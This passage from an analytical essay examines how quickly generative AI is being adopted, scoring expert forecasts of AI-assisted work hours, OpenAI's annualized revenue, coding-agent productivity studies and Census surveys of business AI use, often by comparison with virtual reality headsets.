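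Bick and colleagues found that, counting from each technology's first mass-market product, generative AI had spread at work as fast as the personal computer, and had spread overall faster than either the computer or the internet. But chatbots had an easier start. Early computer buyers paid thousands of dollars, and internet users needed a computer first, while chatbots reached people through devices they already owned. Their speed is good evidence that a free and useful program can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that people want chatbots more than they wanted computers.

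### Scoring the forecast of work hours

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of 339 AI experts from industry, universities and policy groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports their forecasts of the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist. The median expert expected 4 percent at the end of 2025, 8 percent at the end of 2027 and 18 percent at the end of 2030. "Superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave similar answers. The median member of the public expected 10 percent by 2030.

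This forecast is much easier to score than Gartner's were. It has dates, and the institute said in advance that it would use the Real-Time Population Survey, or a similar study if that one stopped, and that it would take the midpoint if researchers published a range instead of a single number.

According to the FRED Blog, the measured share was 4.1 percent in late 2024 and 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If the share grew steadily in between, it was about 5.5 percent at the end of 2025, so the experts' forecast of 4 percent was too low.

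But the experts started from the wrong number. The institute, using an early version of the survey paper, had told them that the share was 2 percent in September 2024. A later version put it at 4.1 percent, and by the revised figures the share had already reached their forecast for the end of 2025 when they made it. They had in effect predicted that the share would double in 15 months, but it grew by only 54 percent in 18 months. Doubling the corrected figure would have given a forecast of about 8 percent for the end of 2025, about 1.5 times the likely result. The panel's overestimate of growth therefore partly offset the error in its starting figure.

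The forecast for 2027 is on track. The share will reach about 8.7 percent by the end of 2027 if it keeps rising by the same number of points a year, or about 10 percent if it keeps growing by the same percentage. The same two methods give 13 and 24 percent for the end of 2030, so 18 percent is still plausible but far from certain.

Unlike the 2027 figure, the 2030 figure would require people to change how they use AI. Among workers who use generative AI each week, the share of work hours it assisted was 15.6 percent in late 2024 and 16.1 percent in May 2026, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. These percentages come from dividing the assisted share of all work hours by the share of workers who use AI each week, and they assume that users work average hours. Nearly all the growth in assisted hours therefore came from new users. FRED Blog suggests that existing users are relying on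 AI more heavily, which could also be true if new users start with light use and pull the average down.

If people who use AI weekly spend 16 percent of their working time on it, half of all workers would have to be weekly users for AI use to reach 8 percent of all work hours. That looks likely by the end of 2027, since the share of workers using AI weekly rose from 26 to 39 percent in the 18 months to May 2026. Reaching 18 percent of work hours is impossible at the same 16 percent, because it would take 112 percent of workers. If 70 percent of workers used AI weekly, each would have to use it for about a quarter of their working time to reach 18 percent.

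There is some evidence that AI use deepens with practice. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) combines the survey with a government list of the tasks in each occupation. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but use reaches half of workers in only 40 percent of occupations and fewer than 3 percent of tasks. The paper describes this use as widespread but shallow. Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, even compared with people doing similar work. Part of this difference arises because people who found AI useless had stopped using it by then. Second Life's users also had years to practice, but their number did not grow.

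AI may remain unusable for some work. Nobody in the survey reported using it to drive a truck or collect specimens from patients. Privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes also seem to limit use. A common method of predicting AI use from job descriptions suggested that 61 percent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use it, but 16.8 percent did. A similar method greatly underestimated use among special education teachers and laundry workers, about half of whom use AI.

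The measure has two weaknesses. First, workers report their time in broad bands, so researchers can calculate only a minimum and a maximum. For late 2024 these were 1.6 and 6.6 percent, a gap wider than all the growth since. The trend is more reliable than the level because the method stays the same. Second, the measure could be low even when AI saves a lot of time. One LEAP panelist asked what happens when AI turns a five-hour legal brief into a 30-minute job. If the worker fills the remaining time with unassisted work, the measure counts the half hour that AI assisted but not the four and a half hours it saved.

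LEAP's experts also forecast AI capabilities, and one of those forecasts has already turned out too slow. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported. Meanwhile, the use of AI during work hours grew more slowly than the panel expected, so better AI does not automatically mean that people use it for more of the day.

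### Revenue is a forecast too

Investors care more about money than hours, and the figure they usually see is annualized revenue. This is what a company would take in over a year if current conditions continued, so it contains a forecast. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI combines its income from active subscriptions over a month or a quarter with a projection, based on recent use, of what customers will spend on its products in a year.

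OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. That was about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent less than the company had hoped for, which implies a target of roughly $62 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, according to The Next Web. At a steady $50 billion a year, fourth-quarter revenue should be about $12.5 billion, so it will soon be possible to check the $50 billion estimate against the company's accounts.

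In September, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. AI companies' shares fell in October in response to a report that the true number was much lower (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Axios reported that the $70 billion included the full value of sales through partners, such as cloud-computing firms, that sell access to OpenAI's models to their own customers and keep part of the money. The lower number did not mean that customers had suddenly stopped paying.

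Suppose customers spend $45 billion a year with OpenAI directly and $25 billion through partners, which keep $20 billion and pass on $5 billion. Revenue is $70 billion if partner sales are counted in full and $50 billion if only the money that reaches OpenAI is counted. Direct sales of $30 billion and sales of $40 billion through partners that keep half would give the same two totals. The $20 billion difference is the partners' share, which isn't enough to work out how much they sell.

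Both rules are defensible. The full count includes everything customers spend, so it is a better measure of demand, while the smaller count is a better guide to whether OpenAI can pay its bills. A reader who mixed the two, comparing $70 billion in September with $50 billion in November, could conclude that sales had fallen by more than a quarter when they were flat. Axios also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, counts partner sales in full, so the two companies' figures are not directly comparable. People estimating Meta's headset revenue may have made a similar mistake by confusing shoppers' spending with the company's income.

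OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn, after growth of 50 percent between the second and third quarters, is harder to dismiss. Landymore reports that insiders blamed the weak reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2, and customers who were not increasing their spending. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI pointed to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses. A spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that the company was "still in the very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential.

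Headset makers have said the same for years, and OpenAI's claim also needs a date and an amount before anyone can test it. But two flat months are much weaker evidence of a ceiling than four years of falling headset shipments. OpenAI is also only part of the market. Landymore describes Anthropic as dominating sales to businesses, so some of the money OpenAI expected may have gone to its rival. $50 billion a year for one AI company is already more than the $45 billion Goldman Sachs expected the whole world to spend on headsets in 2025.

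### Data centers instead of a device

A VR headset does most of its own computing, so once Meta has sold one, an extra hour of play costs the company almost nothing. A chatbot runs in a data center, and the AI company has to pay for the chips and electricity used for every answer.

Weak hardware therefore affects the two products differently. A buyer in 1995 could not get a good headset at any reasonable price, but a chatbot user can get a good answer on a cheap phone if the company has a chip free to produce it. When chips are short, the company has to ration them by limiting messages, giving free users a smaller model, making everyone wait longer, or raising prices. People can still use the product, but they get less out of it.

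Heavy use of a chatbot can also hurt the company that sells it. If a short answer costs a third of a cent to produce, a free user who asks ten questions a day costs the company about $12 a year. If a long research report costs 50 cents, a subscriber who pays $20 a month and asks for three reports a day brings in $240 a year and costs almost $550. Real costs differ and keep changing, but any company that charges a flat fee for a service with a cost per use faces this problem.

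So far, the shortage seems to have reduced profits more than the number of users. The share of American adults using generative AI grew as fast in the year to May 2026 as before, and insiders attributed OpenAI's flat revenue to its customers' spending, not a lack of chips. The effect on use per person is harder to see, because limits on free accounts hide the demand that companies choose not to serve. Some of the shallow use that the St. Louis Fed found could come from people who reach a limit and go back to doing the task themselves.

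LEAP's experts did not expect limits on supply to stop AI's growth. Murphy and colleagues asked them how much of America's electricity AI would consume, and the median forecast was 4 percent in 2027 and 7 percent in 2030, up from an estimated 1 percent in 2024. Those who gave low figures mentioned how long data centers take to build, the supply of chips and the availability of power. Others thought more efficient chips would make AI cheaper and so increase its use. Some of the electricity will go to training new models rather than serving users.

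OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $13.5 billion, more than its revenue. The loss includes research and the training of future models, so it does not show that OpenAI sells answers for less than they cost. Allen argues that whether data center investment can last depends on how many tokens people use and at what price. Tokens are the word fragments that AI models read and write, and companies often charge by the token. Allen adds that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the spending.

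### Karpf's comparison with the metaverse

When Meta retreated from the metaverse in 2026, many people online argued that AI might not be inevitable either, since Silicon Valley had said the same of the metaverse. Karpf, who had predicted in 2021 that the metaverse would fail for lack of demand, agreed that no technology is inevitable but warned against taking the comparison too far. People dropped the metaverse once the novelty wore off, but they have kept using chatbots, and Karpf worried that some were becoming addicted to them.

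Karpf also argues that generative AI companies spend far more than they can expect to earn, oversell their products, and push them into medicine, law, education and therapy, for which he thinks they are badly suited. He says the technology damages public goods, including the web. He describes most of these problems as overreliance, by companies that bet too much on AI and by users whose skills fade as they rely on it.

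The survey data support Karpf on demand and, to a degree, on overreliance. *52% of U.S. adults now use AI large language models like ChatGPT*, a 2025 Elon University survey, found that 33 percent of users had felt they were becoming too dependent on the models and half had felt lazy when using them. The survey did not measure lost skill, but worry about dependence suggests that people were still using the models. There was no comparable worry among Quest owners, most of whom had stopped using their headsets.

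Some evidence also supports the charge of overselling. Wagener reports that American workers who use generative AI say it makes them 15 percent more productive. In the Real-Time Population Survey, workers reported saving 2.2 percent of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026. Even if weekly users accounted for all of those savings, they saved less than 6 percent of their working time. Productivity and time saved are different measures, and both figures rest on workers' own estimates, but the smaller one comes from economists and the larger one from a trade association.

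Karpf's argument is weakest where it separates finances from demand. Demand depends on price, and investors currently pay part of the price of chatbots, as Meta did for the Quest 2 when it sold the headset for less than it cost to make. If AI companies had to cover all their costs from customers, including the cost of developing each new model, they would have to charge more or offer less, and some users would leave. On this view, the companies' financial problem is a demand problem that is not yet visible. OpenAI's customers were reportedly unwilling to spend more this autumn, which may be an early sign of it.

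This is a serious objection to forecasts of AI revenue and to the spending that depends on them, but a much weaker one to forecasts of use. Quest owners stopped wearing headsets they had already paid for, even though another hour of use was free, while chatbot users keep coming back when further use is free. The subsidies also differ in size. Meta's Reality Labs lost more than $9 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI lost about $1.35. Advertising could also let OpenAI earn money from people who would never pay for a subscription, as it does for Facebook.

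Chatbot companies will eventually test demand by raising prices, shrinking free allowances or adding more advertisements. If weekly use barely falls, Karpf will have been right to treat demand as settled. If a large share of users leave, the hundreds of millions of weekly users will have shown demand only at a price that no company could afford to keep offering.

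## AI coding agents

A coding agent is an AI agent that reads a program's files, changes them, runs the program and tries again if something fails. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, far more than most workers spend on generative AI. Developers almost certainly want coding agents, but it is less clear how much of the work the agents do and how much time they save.

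### Amodei's forecast

On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that he thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in "three to six months". In twelve months, he said, it may be writing "essentially all of the code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026. A photo caption in Fortune (2025) left out "may" and "essentially", and had him saying that AI would be writing all code within a year.

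Amodei did not specify whose code he meant, and the accuracy of his forecast depends on whose code is counted. *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming, collects figures that large companies have announced. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company that gives its developers unlimited use of AI tools, and counts pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues check before merging them into the main program. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, a figure from the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. For software in general, the best available clue is Claude Code's share of commits, or saved changes, on GitHub, the main site where developers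 store and share code. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, cites this figure in passing.

| Whose code | Date | Share by AI | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | April 2025 | 20–30% | Code in some projects |
| Google | 2026 | 75% | New code, which engineers then approve |
| He and colleagues' company | April 2026 | About 90% | Pull requests that the company labels as AI's |
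| Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions", which the filing does not define |
| GitHub | Early 2026 | About 4% | Commits by Claude Code alone |

The first two rows are from *Vibe Coding* (2026). Google missed the first deadline, since its share was still 75 percent in 2026. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote almost no pull requests before June 2025 and about 90 percent of them in April 2026, seven months late. Anthropic may have reached 90 percent well before September 2026, because the reported figure covers only that month.

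The forecast was almost certainly wrong for the world's software as a whole. Other tools also write code on GitHub, and some developers remove the label that identifies Claude Code's work, but those tools and unlabeled changes would have had to make up another 86 percent of all commits to bring the total to 90 percent.

For the leading companies, Amodei's forecast was wrong mainly about timing. VR forecasters also said they were only early, but headset shipments then fell. By contrast, the share of code written by AI kept rising, and according to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with signs of agent activity more than doubled after late 2025.

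Amodei was more accurate about what programmers would still do. He said they would have to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. Anthropic's engineers increasingly "direct and review" Claude's work instead of writing code line by line, according to the filing. Amodei also expected AI to take over those tasks eventually, but gave no date.

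### What share and volume measure

Anthropic's filing also reported that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Montoro points out that a "contribution" could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The filing does not disclose how much of Claude's code goes into use without a person editing it.

Even with a clear definition of AI-written code, a high share of it would not measure how much human work AI has replaced. Suppose an engineer produced 100 lines a day in 2024 and now produces 4,500, of which Claude writes 90 percent. The engineer would still be writing 450 lines a day, more than in 2024. The share can pass 90 percent even if people write as much as before, because AI adds code that nobody would otherwise have written.

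Volume is also a poor measure of value. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what an earlier Anthropic figure implied about research. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) used a standard economic formula, in which a researcher's total output grows by a factor of

U = M^β,

where M is the growth in code and β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. If that share was half, an eightfold increase in code gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research.

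The formula assumes that coding can partly replace other work, such as thinking and planning experiments. When Kwa varied how easily it could do so, using 8 as the input, the result stayed between about 2.75 and 2.9. With 45 as the input, the basic formula gives 6.7, but the same variations give results from about 4 to 12. The newer figure is therefore a less precise guide to how much more the engineers achieve, even though it is much larger.

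Kwa also gave reasons why each line of code might be worth less than before. In METR's first trial of AI tools, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 leaves about 4.4, which lowers the gain in research to around twofold. People also ask agents for things they would never have written by hand, such as a chart of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa guessed that such code might be 5 to 20 percent as valuable as normal code. His central estimate was that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

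The jump from 8 to 45 within one quarter is also hard to interpret. By Kwa's figures, code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times that spring. A further rise of more than fivefold by the summer would be much faster than any before it. It may reflect better models, but the two figures also have different base years, and one is per contributor while the other is per engineer.

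Epoch AI, a research group, had three AI models estimate how long an experienced developer would need to reproduce each merged change to OpenAI's Codex without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of such work. This measure is better than counting lines because needlessly long code should not raise the estimate, but it counts a change's hours whether or not anyone needed the change.

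Writing code is also only part of a software company's work. In September 2026, ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* reported that Claude was doing 26 percent of the work of developing Anthropic's new models, up from almost none in February. That is a large rise in seven months, but it is still far below Claude's share of the code.

### Slower, but convinced they were faster

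The best-known test of whether AI tools save time found that they slowed developers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at METR with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and models that Anthropic had released by early 2025.

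Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI than without it.

Some of the lost time went to work that a developer might not count as part of the task. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Fortune that most participants spent a lot of time cleaning up the AI's code to fit their project, even when the code was generally useful. Others lost time writing prompts or waiting for answers.

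The trial was small, and METR's range for the slowdown was 2 to 39 percent. The trial also tested AI where it had the least to offer, since the developers knew their code extremely well and most had only moderate experience with AI. Laboratory experiments on isolated tasks had found speedups of 21 to 56 percent, as He and colleagues note. Those tasks are closer to a demonstration, because the new code does not have to fit with ten years of old code.

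The gap between how much workers think AI helps them and how much studies measure is a good reason to distrust surveys. In a METR survey (2026), technical workers said that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated that it had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown among other developers. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave lower estimates than any other group.

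### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks, and the new recruits took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR considers the results unreliable, mostly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

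Some developers refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had kept tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them by hand, and one completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on three of them but does not affect the others. AI saves 15 percent overall, but if the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial measures no saving. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured.

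Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay and trials that assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI.

The refusals are better evidence of demand than of productivity. METR had cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some developers off, but others said they liked working with AI too much to stop. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. People who turn down paid work to avoid losing a tool clearly value it, whereas most Quest owners stopped using a device they had already bought. But developers in the first trial also valued AI, even though it slowed them down.

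Two large field studies give a better idea of productivity in 2026, though neither assigned the tools at random. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), who work at Microsoft, studied tens of thousands of the company's engineers from January to April. They estimated that engineers who took up Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they would have otherwise. The gain lasted all four months, which is evidence against a novelty effect.

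He and colleagues studied a longer record, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Output hardly changed when the goal was announced. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept growing with practice, and the company came close to doubling its output in the tenth month. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The added pull requests were also larger than before, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces.

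The gains were mostly in newer projects and barely appeared in old ones. This fits METR's first result, because the developers in that study were working on mature projects. Old code may follow unwritten conventions, and developers who know it can already make many changes quickly. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore no longer a good guide to coding agents in general, though it may still apply to some of the hardest work.

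Copilot CLI spread at Microsoft largely through colleagues. When more than a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager already used it, an engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were about three times as high as when none did. A 5 percent chance would become about 14 percent. This looks like the imitation term, q, in the Bass model, although colleagues also do similar work and may adopt a tool for the same reasons. Colleagues make it easier to see what a coding agent can do, but the agent is useful even to someone whose colleagues have never tried it, so this is not the kind of network effect that VR lacked.

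The engineers did not pay for their own use, which can be expensive. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a report that one Meta employee used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which would cost over $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. Shortly after their study ended, Microsoft announced it would cancel most of its engineers' Claude Code licenses and move the engineers to Copilot CLI. Employers' budgets could therefore limit the use of coding agents even if developers are enthusiastic about them.

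### The cost that demonstrations hide

A demonstration of a virtual reality headset lasts a few minutes, so it ends before the wearer's neck hurts. A demonstration of a coding agent similarly shows the agent building a working program in minutes, but not the work of reading thousands of lines of code to find out whether the program is safe to use.

Suppose a change to a program takes ten hours: two to plan, six to write and two to review. An agent cuts the writing to half an hour. If nothing else changes, the job now takes four and a half hours, and the team works 2.2 times as fast. But if unfamiliar code takes twice as long to review, the job takes six and a half hours and the speedup falls to 1.5. If reviewing takes seven and a half hours, the agent saves no time.

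At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Anthropic has run into the same limit on how much people can review. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now build tools to monitor the agents instead.

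The time it takes to review code can fall much faster than the weight of VR headsets, which barely changed between 2016 and 2023, because much of the checking is already automatic. A test is a small program that checks whether the code gives the right answer, often within seconds. An agent can run the tests, read the errors and fix its own mistakes before a person looks at the code. Other AI systems can then review it, and at He and colleagues' company, they were covering more pull requests than human reviewers within months.

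The models that write the code also improve within months. Anthropic released three major models during He and colleagues' study, in September and November 2025 and February 2026. Rijo (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that customers' costs fell sharply from one version of the company's Opus model to the next. But He and colleagues found no clear jump in AI users' output after any of the three releases. The records they used did not show which model each developer used, so the study could have missed an effect. Practice with the tools seems to have mattered more than the new models in those months.

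People can skip a review, but they cannot ignore a sore neck. A study by He and colleagues found that human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Skipping a review may leave a fault that someone else has to fix later, so a fall in review time can mean either that checking has become easier or that people have stopped checking.

So far, the evidence on faults is mixed. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers undid or repaired merged changes no more often than before. But *Vibe Coding* describes data on 22,000 developers from the analytics firm Faros AI, in which review time, bugs per developer and serious incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output up to May 2026. Faros covers far more companies, so its figures are probably closer to typical. He and colleagues chose a company with unusually good conditions and regard its gains as an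 upper bound. Their study also ended in April 2026, perhaps too soon for some faults to have been noticed.

Companies can tell the two possibilities apart by tracking review time and incidents. If the time spent reviewing each change falls and incidents stay level for a year or more, checking now takes less work. If incidents rise as review time falls, the company has only postponed the work.

### Why software came first

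Amodei was surprised that code pulled ahead. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said AI in general had progressed about as he expected, but "I don't know that I would've predicted the specific direction of code" (Patel's transcript). Looking back, software had several advantages.

Coding suits AI agents mainly because computers can check much of the output. A lawyer may not discover a badly drafted clause until the other side sues over it, but a programmer can find many errors by running the program. Tests only catch the errors that someone thought to test for, and they don't show whether a company is building the right product. Even so, when a test fails, an agent can immediately try again, and it can do this many times at little cost.

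Software work is also digital from start to finish. An agent can read the instructions, the code and the record of past changes as files. If it breaks something, developers can usually restore an earlier version, whereas an agent that sends a customer a bad email cannot take it back.

Developers can also adapt their own tools, and the people who build coding agents are among their heaviest users. According to the filing, Claude helps run experiments, prepare training data and write the code for its successors. This lets Anthropic find and fix problems quickly, but it also makes the company unrepresentative of users in general, as headset enthusiasts were for VR. The 90 percent and the 45-fold increase come from a company that has strong reasons to use coding agents as much as possible and can build whatever the agents lack.

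Other office work shares some of these advantages. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's salespeople closed more sales each and that the company processed more contracts as its staff adopted agents. Customers still spend modestly outside software, though. Rijo reports from the filing that people who use Claude's business version for work other than coding account for less than $75 a month each in spending, on average. Low spending is weak evidence about how useful the agents are, because other work may need fewer tokens.

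At the same event in March 2025, Amodei also predicted that within two to four years AI would be able to do "any remote work that humans do", which he thought 70 or 80 percent likely. This is a forecast of capability, due between March 2027 and March 2029. Even if it comes true on time, the difference between new and old software projects suggests that use may spread unevenly. Much of the work in an established organization resembles the old projects. It depends on exceptions, habits and past decisions that people remember but never wrote down, and there is no test to show when an agent gets one of them wrong.

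## AI agents in other business work, and forecasts of economic growth

Few kinds of office work can be checked as quickly as code, which can be tested by running it, so the success of coding agents is weak evidence about how agents will do in payroll, law or sales. Forecasters have still predicted when agents would spread more widely, and some of those dates have passed.

### Forecasts that have come due

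On January 6, 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that people "may see the first AI agents" take up jobs that year and make a real difference to what companies produce. This committed him to little, since "may" allows for the opposite and a handful of agents could be "the first". NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) dropped the caution and began with the claim that agents "will" join the workforce. A Fortune caption later made Amodei's forecast about code sound more certain in much the same way.

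A year later, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport looked into what had gone wrong. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about office work, recalled that OpenAI's chief product officer had also expected ChatGPT to start doing tasks for people in 2025, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

Altman's forecast was right on the loosest reading, because coding agents were writing a growing share of some companies' software by the end of 2025. It failed as most people understood it, which was that agents would do a noticeable amount of ordinary office work. Around the end of the year, fewer than one in five US firms had used AI of any kind in the previous two weeks, and only some of that use involved agents.

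Gartner, whose 2007 forecast for virtual worlds failed, has published several forecasts about AI in business:

| Gartner's forecast | Published | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Firms will abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after a trial version | July 2024 | End of 2025 |
| The vast majority of business applications will include an AI assistant | August 2025 | End of 2025 |
| 40% of business applications will include agents for specific tasks, up from under 5% | August 2025 | End of 2026 |
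| Firms will cancel over 40% of their agent projects | June 2025 | End of 2027 |

The 2024 forecast comes from Gartner (2024), the two August 2025 forecasts from Gartner (2025), and the forecast about cancelled agent projects from a separate release, Gartner (2025). Two of the four deadlines have passed, but scoring those forecasts properly would require a list of all AI projects or all business applications, and no statistical agency keeps one.

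The forecast for the end of 2026 has the same problem, and it also doesn't measure adoption, because it counts the features that software makers ship rather than the work that customers hand over to agents. Television makers similarly put 3D into millions of sets that viewers then watched in 2D. Suppose a firm pays for 50 applications, 20 of which come with an agent, and its staff have switched on only two of those agents. Gartner's 40 percent would be right for that firm, although agents would be doing almost nothing. Some AI products arrive switched off. According to Info-Tech's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup Week of August 31 2026* (2026), OpenAI turned off access to GPT-6 Astra by default for enterprise customers when it released the model in September.

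It is too early to score the forecast of cancelled projects, and the result will depend on which projects count. Suppose firms had started 100 agent projects by mid-2025 and start 300 more by the end of 2027. If they cancel 50 of the early ones and 60 of the later ones, they will have cancelled half of the original projects but only 27.5 percent of the total. They would still have 290 projects running, nearly three times as many as when Gartner made its forecast. The number of projects can therefore grow quickly even if firms cancel many of them. Gartner's own analyst described most agent projects in 2025 as early experiments "mostly driven by hype", and firms usually drop many of their experiments.

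### How many American firms use AI

The best figures on business use come from the US Census Bureau. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million employers outside farming, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). The Bureau splits them into six groups and surveys one group every two weeks, so each firm reports every 12 weeks for a year. The survey asks whether the firm used AI in the past two weeks and whether it expects to in the next six months. According to Allen, about 20,000 firms replied in each round in late 2025. That is only a tenth of each group, so the figures would be biased if firms that use AI were more or less likely to answer than other firms.

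*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure was 32 percent when firms were weighted by number of employees. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that the unweighted share stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December to May and was 19.8 percent on May 3. The share rose among firms with at least 20 employees and barely changed among smaller ones.

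AI use varies widely by industry. In the spring, 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with about 14 percent of retailers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the share was already between 50 and 60 percent.

Most firms that use AI do so narrowly. In the working paper, 57 percent of them used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used AI only to help people with their tasks, not to take tasks over, and only 2 percent of firms said AI had reduced their employment. The survey covers every kind of AI, including chatbots that draft emails, so the share of firms with working agents must be smaller than any of these figures.

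The Bureau's figures from before and after November 2025 are not directly comparable because the survey question changed. The Bureau used to ask about AI used "in producing goods or services", and now asks about AI in any business function. By Allen's figures, the share under the old question rose from about 5.7 to 9.6 percent in the year to September 2025. Three months later it was 18 percent under the new question, but much of that jump came from the change in wording. The change more than doubled the share of manufacturers reporting AI use, probably because a factory whose office staff used AI for marketing could now answer yes.

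The firms' own forecasts have been good. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June about 9 percent were. These forecasts had advantages that Gartner's lacked. The deadline was close, the same survey measured the forecast and the result, and the firms were predicting their own decisions. Their next forecast looks a little high. Around the turn of 2026, firms expected the share to reach 22 percent within six months, a gain of four percentage points. By early May it had risen by less than two points, and the first firms surveyed had only a few weeks left in their six-month period.

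### Why other surveys report far more

Surveys taken at about the same time put AI use anywhere from 18 to 78 percent:

| Measure, late 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms using AI (Census) | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Workers employed at a firm that uses language models, according to executives | 54% |
| Workers employed at a firm that uses any AI, according to executives | 78% |

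The two highest numbers come from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions senior leaders. Allen thinks the numbers differ mainly because the surveys count different things. About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9 percent with 250 or more employ over half of all workers. Large firms use AI most, so a survey that counts workers gives a higher number than one that counts firms.

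Counting workers instead of firms explains only part of the gap, though. The Census Bureau's figure weighted by employment is 32 percent, so weighting accounts for 14 of the 60 points between 18 and 78. About a tenth of the people who answered the Census survey didn't know whether their firm used AI, but even if all of those firms did, the share of firms using it would still be under 30 percent, well below 78.

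Most of the remaining gap probably comes from what people count as use and from who answers. If one team at a company with 10,000 employees tries a chatbot, the company can truthfully report that it has adopted AI, and all 10,000 then count as working at an AI-using firm. Allen suggests that firms may leave out such minor cases when answering the Census survey, which the Bureau designed to capture significant use. Senior leaders may also feel pressure to report that they use AI. In the executives' survey, the most commonly reported amount of use was up to one hour a week.

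The executives' survey is therefore best used as an upper limit on how many workers could have access to AI through their employer. Investors who treat 78 percent as the share of work that AI has reached are making the same mistake as journalists who counted Second Life's registered accounts as users.

### Benchmarks and usable work

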